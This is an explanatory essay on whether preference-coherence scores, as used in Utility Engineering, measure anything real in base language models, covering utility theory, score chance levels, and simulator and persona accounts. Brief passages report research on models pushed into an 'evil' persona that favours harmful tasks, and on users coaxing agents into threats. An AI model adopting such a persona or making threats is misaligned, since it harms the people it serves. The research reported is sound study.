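# Whether preference-coherence metrics are meaningful for base language models

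## Base models, preferences and the question about coherence

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Preference-coherence metrics measure how closely a language model's choices fit one consistent ranking. To compute them, researchers describe two outcomes, ask the model which it would prefer, and repeat this over many pairs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied such metrics to 23 models and concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. It is much less clear what these metrics measure in a base model, whose training text comes from many authors who did not all want the same things.

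### Predicting text, and training an assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the developers take a real document, compare the model's probabilities at each position with the token that appears there, and adjust the network to make that token more probable. They minimise the sum, over all positions t, of −log P(token t | all earlier tokens). That sum does not depend on whether the text is true or its advice is good. Training treats an essay for a policy and an essay against it the same way, making each more probable in the kind of context where people write it. To generate text, one draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

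A base model's training documents include books, news articles, code and forum conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting such material well requires some model of the people in it. In one of its examples, a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and that they can't both get the job. A persona is a character or author whose writing style and pattern of choices a model reproduces. On the simulator view, a base model produces many personas and is not itself any one of them.

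A base model will answer questions if an answer is the likely continuation of the text in front of it. Marks and colleagues describe an early technique of this sort, from 2021, in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of the user's request and let the model carry on the pattern. The network itself stays the same in that case. Post-training changes it, usually in several stages:

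- In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example requests with good responses.
- In preference training, they supply pairs of responses, one better than the other, and make the better one more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. The "preferences" here belong to whoever or whatever ranked the pairs.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward signal, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, strengthens the ones that score well.

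*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this whole path for one family of models, with the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model) published. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to help it handle long documents. Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning followed.

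Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked-out reasoning traces into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. The model is still only learning to predict text at this stage, but some of that text already reads like an assistant's responses. So a recent base model doesn't reflect only what people have written, and if it answers a question the way an assistant would, the midtraining data may be why.

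### Preference relations and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". "Subjective" means that the evaluation belongs to someone, whether a person or a group. The formalism doesn't use this requirement, so it is easy to forget.

The notation x ≽ y means that an agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. This preference relation is complete if, for any two alternatives x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both, which is indifference). It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions coherent. Someone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x has cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity.

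A utility function u assigns a number to each alternative so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite set of alternatives, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. If u exists, the relation is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Conversely, suppose the relation is complete and transitive, and let u(x) be the number of alternatives z, including x itself, for which x ≽ z. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every alternative counted for y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so the alternatives counted for y include all those counted for x as well as y itself, which is not counted for x. Hence u(y) > u(x).

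Utilities fitted to simple choices represent only the ranking of the options. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* describes a chooser who takes Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over Lays crisps. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent these choices, and so do 100, 10 and −100. Utilities of 4, 2 and 3 do not, because they put Lays above Kit Kats. Any change that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function, so we can't infer from the choices whether a Kit Kat is worth twice as much as a bag of crisps. The gaps between utilities are meaningful only if we add something else, such as choices between gambles or an assumption about how random errors arise.

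The proof also doesn't depend on where the ranking came from. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option makes complete and transitive choices, and a utility function can represent them. It would get a perfect coherence score, but that wouldn't show that the program cares about what the options describe.

A transitivity test also requires the tester to decide beforehand what counts as the same option in the same situation. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, lists among their working assumptions that preferences stay fairly stable and do not depend on context or framing. Without some such assumption, no set of preferences could fail the test. The chapter's example is Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. His cycle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different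 options. The tester's decision is mostly a technicality with a human subject, but it matters a great deal with a base model because the surrounding text determines whose answer the model is predicting.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what someone says they prefer when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. The two often diverge in people. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, treating the principles a model gives in response to general prompts as its stated preferences and the pattern of its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences.

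Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's answer to a hypothetical scenario is only a stated preference, however detailed the scenario is. They object on these grounds to an earlier design by Gu, Wang and Han, in which the model is told that it controls a trolley heading for five people. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its response and then has to do that task, for instance converting five temperatures to Celsius rather than ten. By this standard, the method in *Utility Engineering* measures stated preferences, which is also how Mazeika and colleagues describe it. The model chooses between outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot", but it doesn't receive the outcome it chooses.

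The stricter design, in which the model works through the list it chose, tells us less about a base model than about an assistant. A base model produces both the choice and the work as continuations of one document. If the text so far shows somebody picking the short list, the likely next passage shows that person converting five temperatures. Doing the conversions would show that the document is consistent, but it's hard to see what else it would show.

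If preference is defined as consistent choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, then a base model with consistent answers has preferences by definition. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that economists do not and cannot work with such a definition, because choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Romeo takes poison when he could in fact elope with Juliet, but this doesn't show that he prefers death to eloping, because he thinks she is dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main alternatives. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which people have and machines lack, although a machine's behaviour may still look like choice from a ranking. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, so a machine could have a preference, but only if that preference helped produce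 its behaviour.

### What a coherent set of choices could show

A high coherence score may lead a reader to any of three conclusions that each need their own evidence: that the model's choices are consistent, that they express the model's own preferences rather than those of someone it imitates, or that those preferences guide what the model does.

The score directly addresses only consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with theorems like those above because the test needs no outside judgement of which answers are right. If a set of choices meets all the conditions, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational. Andrews also notes that the conditions do not restrict which objective explains the choices, so it could be a terrible one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, add that fitting a utility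 function to a fixed set of stated preferences is a weak test in any case. They check whether the ranking extends to new cases. For example, a model that picks A over B should, except in unusual cases, also pick an improved version of A over B.

Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree. An assistant has a default role, but a base model takes whatever role the text implies. If a prompt opens as an interview with a retired accountant who hates risk, and 500 forced choices follow, the answers might well fit a single ranking almost perfectly. The natural reading is that the model kept the accountant in character and the ranking is the accountant's. If the same 500 questions are asked without the introduction, each answer may come from a different imagined author, and a poor score would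 then reflect disagreement among those authors rather than one chooser's indecision. Marks and colleagues make the same distinction. They think it sensible to discuss the beliefs and goals of the characters David and Linda, but fraught to attribute any to the language model that wrote them.

It is harder to test whether a model's preferences guide what it does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and compared the answers with utilities they had already fitted. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore extends beyond the "A or B" format, but only to other answers to hypothetical questions. The experiments by Wang and colleagues go further, because the model's choice determines what it does next.

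Some of these conclusions can be true of an example while others are false. The accountant's choices are consistent and guide everything the accountant says later in that document, but they are not the model's, at least not in any sense that would carry over to the next prompt.

### Why the base checkpoint matters

Suppose a ranking fitted to some of a base model's choices correctly predicts 65% of the rest, and the same method gives 90% for the assistant made from that model. (These figures are invented.) The increase measures how much preferences grew during post-training only if both scores measure preferences, and the base model's score may not. The base model may have mostly answered "A" regardless of what option A was, in which case the increase shows that the model learned to answer the question. Or its answers may have averaged over many imagined speakers, in which case the increase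 shows that the model settled on one speaker.

A high score at the base stage could be read the opposite way, as evidence that the preferences existed before anyone trained an assistant. Some researchers already lean this way. Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models have similar utilities and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in the training objectives. The models they tested nearly always preferred questions whose ideal answers resemble what models write when given no direction, and post-training does not seem to reward that. Base checkpoints are the natural place to test either idea, if their scores can be interpreted.

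Checkpoints from each stage of training exist, at least for smaller open models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions and follows OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B through each stage. One branch of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model without instruction tuning first, which could help separate the effects of the two. Other developers release less; Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, has no published base version.

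Such measurements are hard to identify in the literature because many papers use "base model" for whatever unmodified model a project started from. If a team fine-tunes a chat model to change its political opinions, the "base" column in its results may well refer to the original chat model, which had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In that case, a coherence score from that column is a score for an assistant. Model names are not a reliable guide either. In the list of models in *Represented but misread*, "Qwen3-8B" is the post-trained model and its base version has the suffix "-Base", whereas "OLMo-2-1124-7B" is the base model and its assistant version has the suffix "-Instruct".

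From here on, "base model" means a language model trained only to predict text, and "post-trained model" means a base model after further training on instructions, on human or AI feedback, or by reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned model is therefore post-trained, even if a paper calls it a base model. Olmo 3 Base counts as a base model even though its midtraining included instruction data. That data may explain anything assistant-like in its answers.

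## How preference-coherence scores are computed

Mazeika and colleagues begin with 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. Some happen to "you", such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others happen to the world, such as global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers give the model two outcomes, Option A and Option B, in a forced-choice question. They present the options as observations about the state of the world, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tell the model to respond with only "A" or "B".

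The prompt doesn't specify the state of the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation because different models can assume different states. In their example, a model may place little value on news of a cancer cure if it assumes that one already exists.

### Collecting the choices

The model answers each question ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, so the answers come from its unaltered probabilities. The researchers then swap the two options and collect ten more answers, because many models favor one letter. If the model picks the kayak in 14 of the 20 answers, the observed rate for the kayak is 70%. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome 10 times out of 20, and Mazeika and colleagues interpret this tie as indifference.

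With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking a model about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask about 2N log₂ N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. That comes to 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, so each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons.

An algorithm picks the pairs. It first compares every outcome with two others chosen at random and fits provisional utilities. It then adds pairs in batches of 500 and refits after each batch. A pair qualifies for the next batch if the gap between its provisional utilities is among the smallest 10% for pairs not yet compared, and if its outcomes are among the 20% with the fewest comparisons. When too few pairs qualify, the algorithm loosens both limits.

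The pairs most useful for working out a ranking are close calls, where the model's answers split most evenly. Averaging over these pairs will make a model look less decided than averaging over random ones. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different scores just because they chose their pairs differently. Mazeika and colleagues test the fit on randomly chosen pairs that they did not use for fitting.

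### Fitting the utilities

The next step turns the observed rates into one utility per outcome, using a Thurstonian model. This is a statistical model of choice in which each outcome's utility is a bell-curve variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Whenever a choice comes up, the chooser draws a utility for x and another for y, independently, and takes the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, here with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². So the probability of choosing x over y is

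P = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The fitting procedure adjusts 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed rates. The mean μ is the outcome's fitted utility.

Adding the same constant to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every σ by the same positive number. A fitted utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The probabilities depend on the gap between two outcomes' means relative to their σs. Measuring that gap requires assuming that random errors follow bell curves, while simply ranking snacks does not require this assumption.

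A common alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score and sets the log-odds of choosing x over y equal to the difference between their scores. In practice it behaves much like a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has the same σ.

### The scores and their chance levels

**Held-out accuracy** measures how often the fitted utilities correctly predict choices that were not used to fit them. A prediction is correct if the outcome the model chose more often has the higher fitted utility. Random guessing gives 50% on average.

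**Decisiveness** is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one of the two items. It is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 1 if every choice is certain. Mazeika and colleagues report a related measure, average confidence, the average probability of the more likely option. If both use the same probabilities, decisiveness is twice the average confidence, minus 1.

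The chance level of average confidence depends on the number of answers per pair. Twenty flips of a fair coin seldom split exactly 10–10, and on average the more frequent side gets 58.8% of them. Mazeika and colleagues ran their pipeline on simulated coin flips and got 58.7%, so an average confidence of 59% from 20 answers per pair is no evidence of any preference.

**The cycle rate** is the probability that three sampled choices, one for each pair among three outcomes, form a loop. The loop can run in either direction, so the rate is

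P(x over y) · P(y over z) · P(z over x) + P(y over x) · P(z over y) · P(x over z).

Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Coin flips make all eight equally likely, so random answers have a cycle rate of 25% and are transitive the other 75% of the time. A cycle rate of 20% is therefore close to chance.

**Strong stochastic transitivity** is a condition on choice probabilities. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z at least 80% of the time. The score is the share of triples that meet the condition.

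A chooser whose probabilities are all exactly one half meets the condition in every triple. But if we estimate those probabilities from a limited number of answers, a quarter of the triples will show a loop in the majority choices, which breaks the condition. In the others, the pair made up of the top and bottom outcomes has to be the most lopsided of the three, which happens by chance a third of the time. The pass rate from noise alone is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, ignoring ties.

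A good Thurstonian fit does not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity, because outcomes may differ in σ. Suppose x, y and z have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and σ is 4 for x but 0.5 for y and z. Then x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 92% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% here, and the large σ for x keeps the rate below that even though the utilities rank the outcomes clearly.

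### The results, and the models behind them

Mazeika and colleagues describe their sample as 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Larger models had higher held-out accuracy, more confident choices and fewer cycles, with the cycle rate falling below 1% for the largest. The conference version of the paper, from NeurIPS 2025, adds exact figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside the coin flips:

| | GPT-4o | Simulated coin flips |
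|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Log probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o's average confidence corresponds to a decisiveness of about 0.81, and its fitted utilities correctly predict which option it prefers in more than 90% of held-out pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues plot cycle rates as base-10 logarithms. On that scale, GPT-4o's rate is about 2.5%, so the "below 1%" figure must refer to other models. The coin flips come out at about 33%, although they should form cycles 25% of the time. The paper does not give a formula for the cycle probability, so it is hard to tell why these figures differ. The discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the coin flips, but comparing these rates with those from another study would be unwise.

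None of the models was a base model. The appendices to both versions actually list 33 models by full name, 28 with open weights and 5 proprietary, and all are chat or instruction-tuned. For example, the list includes OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct but not its base version. Mazeika and colleagues used this list for most of their experiments and report no base-model results in the rest.

Their claim that coherent preferences emerge with scale is therefore based on comparing larger assistants with smaller ones. We can't use their data to determine whether the coherence was there before post-training, or to test their suggestion that shared pretraining data makes models' utilities alike.

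### Order and strength

A small example shows how differently the scores respond to the same ranking. Take three outcomes with utilities 1, 0 and −1, and let σ = 1 for each. Neighbouring outcomes are 1 apart, so the better one wins with probability Φ(1/√2), about 0.76. The top and bottom outcomes are 2 apart, and the top one wins with probability Φ(2/√2), about 0.92. The cycle rate is

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08 + 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92 ≈ 0.10,

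and decisiveness is the average of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.84, or about 0.63.

If the utilities are divided by ten, to 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and σ stays at 1, the ranking is the same but the probabilities fall to about 0.53, 0.53 and 0.56.

| | Coin flips | Utilities 1, 0, −1 | Utilities 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | 25% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Decisiveness | 0 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | holds | holds | holds |
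| Accuracy of the true ranking, 20 answers per pair | 50% | over 99% | 63% |

(The first three rows use exact probabilities. The last row asks how often the majority of 20 answers agrees with the true ranking, counting a tie as half right.)

By the cycle rate, the chooser with small utilities is almost indistinguishable from a coin. To see why, write the probabilities for the two neighbouring pairs as ½ + α and ½ + β, and the probability that the top outcome beats the bottom one as ½ + γ. Multiplying out the formula for the cycle rate gives

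cycle rate = ¼ + αβ − γ(α + β).

Every term after the ¼ is a product of two deviations from one half, so when the utilities shrink in the example, decisiveness falls by a factor of about 8 while the distance between the cycle rate and 25% falls by a factor of about 64. This makes the cycle rate the wrong measure for a chooser with weak but orderly preferences. Telling 24.8% from 25% at two standard errors would take more than 100,000 sampled triples, whereas about 1,300 answers per pair would be enough to tell that the neighbouring probabilities are 53% and not 50%.

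The formula also implies that the cycle rate can't exceed 25% if strong stochastic transitivity holds, because γ is then at least as large as α and β. A rate clearly above 25% therefore points to a real violation, which weak preferences alone would not produce.

Decisiveness measures only the strength of preferences. A chooser that always takes x over y, y over z and z over x has a decisiveness of 1 even though it has no ranking. Strong stochastic transitivity constrains the order of the choice probabilities but not how far they are from one half. The cycle rate depends on both strength and order, and when preferences are weak it mostly reflects their weakness.

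With only 20 answers per pair, weak preferences lower held-out accuracy even when they follow a consistent ranking. Someone who knew the true ranking of the shrunken utilities would still score only 63%, because the majority of 20 answers would often favor the lower-ranked option. Held-out accuracy is usually treated as a measure of order, but it would measure order alone only with unlimited answers per pair. A low score for a base model could mean that it has no ranking, or that it has a weak one and the researchers sampled too few answers to detect it.

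Log-probability scoring removes this problem because the researchers read the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling answers. A 53% preference is then recorded as 53% every time, and the true ranking of the shrunken utilities would score 100%. However, very small differences now count in full, including any that come from the wording of the prompt.

Mazeika and colleagues also test whether the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. They fit a utility to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, using the model's choices involving that gamble. They then compare it with the probability-weighted average of the two prizes' utilities. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps would preserve the ranking but generally worsen this match, so the comparison is a stricter test than any score based only on order. The mismatch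 was smaller in more capable models, though again all of them were post-trained.

### Is a utility function too easy to fit?

A standard objection to fitted utilities is that they are too easy to find. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a general version of this argument, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. The first premise is easy to establish if we can define the utility function after the fact, by assigning 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else.

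That move works only if no option appears in more than one choice. A forum comment, *any possible set of behaviors can be construed as maximizing some utility*, notes that when options recur, the choices can form a cycle. In Mazeika and colleagues' design, each outcome appears about 36 times, so there are many opportunities for a cycle to form.

A milder form of the complaint applies to their design. In the algorithm's first round, each outcome is compared with two others, so the comparisons form rings. Some ranking fits all the answers in a ring unless every answer points the same way around. If the answers are coin flips, the probability of that is 2/2ⁿ for a ring of n, or about 0.2% for a ring of ten. So after 500 comparisons among 500 outcomes, some ranking will very likely fit random answers perfectly.

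With more comparisons, the fits are no longer perfect, but the scores are still inflated. Suppose that each outcome has 36 comparisons, all settled by coin flips, and we rank the outcomes by their number of wins. The ranking will agree with about 59% of those flips, because each flip helped decide the order. A procedure that searches for the best ranking would agree with even more. Fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices and measuring the fit on that same set therefore overstates coherence, most of all when there are few comparisons per outcome.

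GPT-4o's 92% held-out accuracy can't be an artefact of having 1,000 parameters to adjust, because a ranking fitted to coin flips can't predict new flips. In the coin-flip baseline run by Mazeika and colleagues, held-out accuracy fell to 50.3%. GPT-4o's answers on some pairs carry information about its answers on others, and a single ordering captures most of that information.

Coherence tests can also be too easy when they involve few goods and budgets. Andrews discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide a relatively small number of budgets between two goods at varying prices. They scored it with the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for choices that fit a utility function and generally lower the more one has to tighten the budgets to remove contradictions. The model averaged above 0.997 in every domain, but this is informative only to the extent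 that a careless chooser would have scored lower. Andrews suggests that such tests may be more demanding in richer settings.

Held-out accuracy checks only the direction of each choice, not its probability, so a fit that predicts 95% where the model chose an outcome 55% of the time counts as fully correct.

The held-out pairs are also only new combinations of the same 500 outcomes, and both outcomes in each pair have already appeared in dozens of other comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues instead test the ranking on altered versions of the options. They find substantial remaining incoherence, which Andrews cites as a reason to regard the strength of the original result as contested.

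Mazeika and colleagues varied the question by translating it into six other languages, introducing typos, rewording the request, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing it inside long records of software work. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, so the ranking is unlikely to be a quirk of one prompt. But both models are assistants, and their default role may well stay the same whether the question is in English or Korean, so the result may not carry over to a base model.

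"Utility Engineering" also looks for the ranking inside the networks, using linear probes, which are simple predictors trained to estimate an outcome's utility from a network's internal activations. The probes were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they did nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities. The larger network therefore carries information from which one can recover the ranking, so the ranking is not just a product of fitting a curve to its answers. However, a network that models how a character would choose would also need to carry such information.

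Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a ranking belongs to the model or to a character it is playing, as one of the researchers' own experiments illustrates. They put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual questions and fitted a separate set of utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct played all of the politicians, so high held-out accuracy for any one of them would describe the politician being played rather than the network itself.

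## What a text predictor could be said to prefer

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answers as the assistant its developers trained unless it is told to be someone else, such as Joe Biden. A base model has no trained role, so for every prompt it is unclear whose preferences the answers express. They might be nobody's, or they might belong to each persona the model adopts or to a default persona. They might also belong to the network, either as preferences about prediction or as a value system of the kind Mazeika and colleagues describe.

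### The simulator view

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compares a text predictor to the laws of physics. A person with a goal and a rock both move according to those laws, but nobody infers from the person's goal that the laws have one. Similarly, one rule for continuing text (the simulator) can produce characters with goals (simulacra), including two with opposite goals in the same scene. janus generalizes this as the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

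janus also expects a utility function to describe such a model badly. People in the training text have conflicting goals and rarely pursue them well. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not a step towards anybody's goal. And where the next token is uncertain, the training loss rewards the model for spreading its probability, whereas a utility maximiser should settle on the best option. This matters for coherence scores. If 60% of the people who might have written a passage prefer option A, the ideal predictor gives "A" a probability of 60%. Its decisiveness on that pair is only 0.2, and better training would not raise it.

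*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the view with the game of 20 questions. A player asks a dialogue agent to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The agent generates answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object at the start, so each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the response, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the agent's character works the same way. At any point there is a distribution over characters who fit the text so far, and the model never commits to one.

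If a model answers fifty forced-choice questions in one document and the answers fit a single ranking, the preferences behind that ranking could have formed as the model answered, rather than existing before the first question.

### A mixture of authors

The simulator view has a simple mathematical form. Let c be the text so far, u a possible continuation and z a possible author. Then

P(u | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(u | z, c).

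For each author, we multiply the probability that they wrote the text so far by the probability that they would continue it with u, then add up the results. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) writes the sum as an integral and includes the author's emotions, beliefs and goals in z.

The formula is a statement about probabilities that holds for any z, even one that sorts documents by length, so it is not evidence that a network represents authors. The empirical claim is that something inside the network tracks who is writing. Andreas (2022) tested this claim in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each article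 has one author, and the types are equally common.

Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

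That may be as high as the accuracy could go. Suppose that each token is one proposition and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author's first five propositions all come from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, in which case the article looks like the work of an A-type or B-type author. The best possible guesser is therefore right (1 + 1 + 15/16)/3 = 97.9% of the time.

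The encyclopedia's articles contradict one another, so the model as a whole has no coherent opinion about the world they describe, but it can reproduce the opinions of one author at a time. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition. The argument seems to apply equally to desires, which Andreas also treats as a hidden property of the people who wrote the text.

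The weight a base model gives each author depends on its training data. In the comments on *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist's post about the origins of the assistant character, a reader suggests an AI that simulates every person in the world. A reply points out that this is roughly a base model, except that the training data leaves many people out and represents the rest very unevenly.

A short description of the author only partly narrows the distribution. Kang and colleagues note that a few traits fit many people, so two runs from the same description can produce people who disagree about everything else. They don't consider this an error in the model, because the experimenter has described a group and sampled two of its members. Long narrative backstories come closer to specifying one person.

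Post-training changes the model's weights. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, this selects and refines one of the base model's many personas, the Assistant. Each training example makes the sort of character who would have given that response more probable. In terms of the formula, Kang and colleagues say that the personality in z then hardly depends on c. Marks and colleagues think it would go too far to say that post-training only selects and refines a persona, but they regard the Assistant's traits as a key determinant of how the finished system behaves.

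### Three accounts of what a preference is

Whether any of these candidates has preferences depends on what a preference is. On the least demanding account, it is a disposition to choose. A base model has dispositions, since it gives "A" a definite probability after any text. But these dispositions are specific to the text, and a new opening paragraph can reverse them.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses how the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman apply this view to language models. They look for something whose behaviour a fairly simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires would predict, without dividing the system into more pieces than necessary. The network as a whole doesn't qualify because its behaviour varies too much between contexts, so they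 instead attribute beliefs and desires to the model as it runs in a single conversation. An interpretationist should take held-out accuracy seriously, because it measures how well one attributed ranking predicts new choices. The difficulty is deciding which choices to group together before fitting the ranking.

Beyond successful prediction, representationalists require an internal state that represents the options and plays the right part in producing the choice. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, philosophers often distinguish such states by their direction of fit: a belief's function is to match the world, while a desire's is to make the world match it.

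That distinction complicates attributing preferences to a base model. Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities to match the text, just as a belief should be adjusted to fit the world. If the model gives "A" a probability of 70%, the natural reading is that it estimates a 70% chance that the document continues with "A". The estimate may concern a desire, but one that belongs to the document's imagined author.

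### Nobody's preferences, or each persona's

Writing specifically about base models, Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no preferences of its own, not even simulated ones. A character can appear to have preferences to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. When users coax a dialogue agent into making threats, they have found a character that the base model can support, and inferring a hidden agenda would be a mistake.

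An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits this answer. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides which of two tasks the assistant must do, and had the model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. One task was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourites, such as finding the probability of rolling a seven with two dice. The other was among its least favourite, such as planning how to poison a city's water supply. With those two example tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin land on the dice task's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. A pure predictor should do this, because a fair coin's result doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

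The researchers chose the tasks based on the assistant's preferences, so the test could have missed preferences that only the base model has. Still, a network that had anything like ordinary human values and tended to let them affect its predictions should have shown some preference against mass poisoning.

All of this is compatible with the personas having preferences. Beckmann and Butlin argue that coherent values in language models are found in personas and that there is no obvious alternative place for them. They use "persona" more narrowly than most, to mean a stable profile, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that can be identified again in another context. The Assistant qualifies, as does the "evil" persona that emerges when researchers fine-tune a model on narrow bad behaviour such as writing insecure code. Charles Darwin, when a model is prompted to play him, is only a role,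 which is a shallower profile on top of whichever persona is active.

They also have evidence that a persona depends partly on the network's internal state, not only on the text of the conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a post-trained model, had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged and edited the activations the network had stored for its own earlier turns, shifting them by about 15% along a direction associated with the usual assistant. When asked "who are you?", the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a "language model", each ten times out of ten.

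Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in that internal state. They fitted utilities to choices between tasks made by Gemma-3-27B, which is also post-trained, and trained a linear probe to estimate these utilities from the network's activations. Under the default Assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. Under an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points above. By adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it for the other, the researchers could move the rate of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign. This is close to what a representationalist asks for, an internal state that tracks how good an option is for the current persona and affects the choice.

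None of this evidence comes from base models, and it is unclear how much of it applies to them. A character that a base model invents for one paragraph may never appear again, so it would probably count as a role by Beckmann and Butlin's definition. An assistant's roles are layered on the Assistant persona, but it's hard to say what would underlie a role in a base model.

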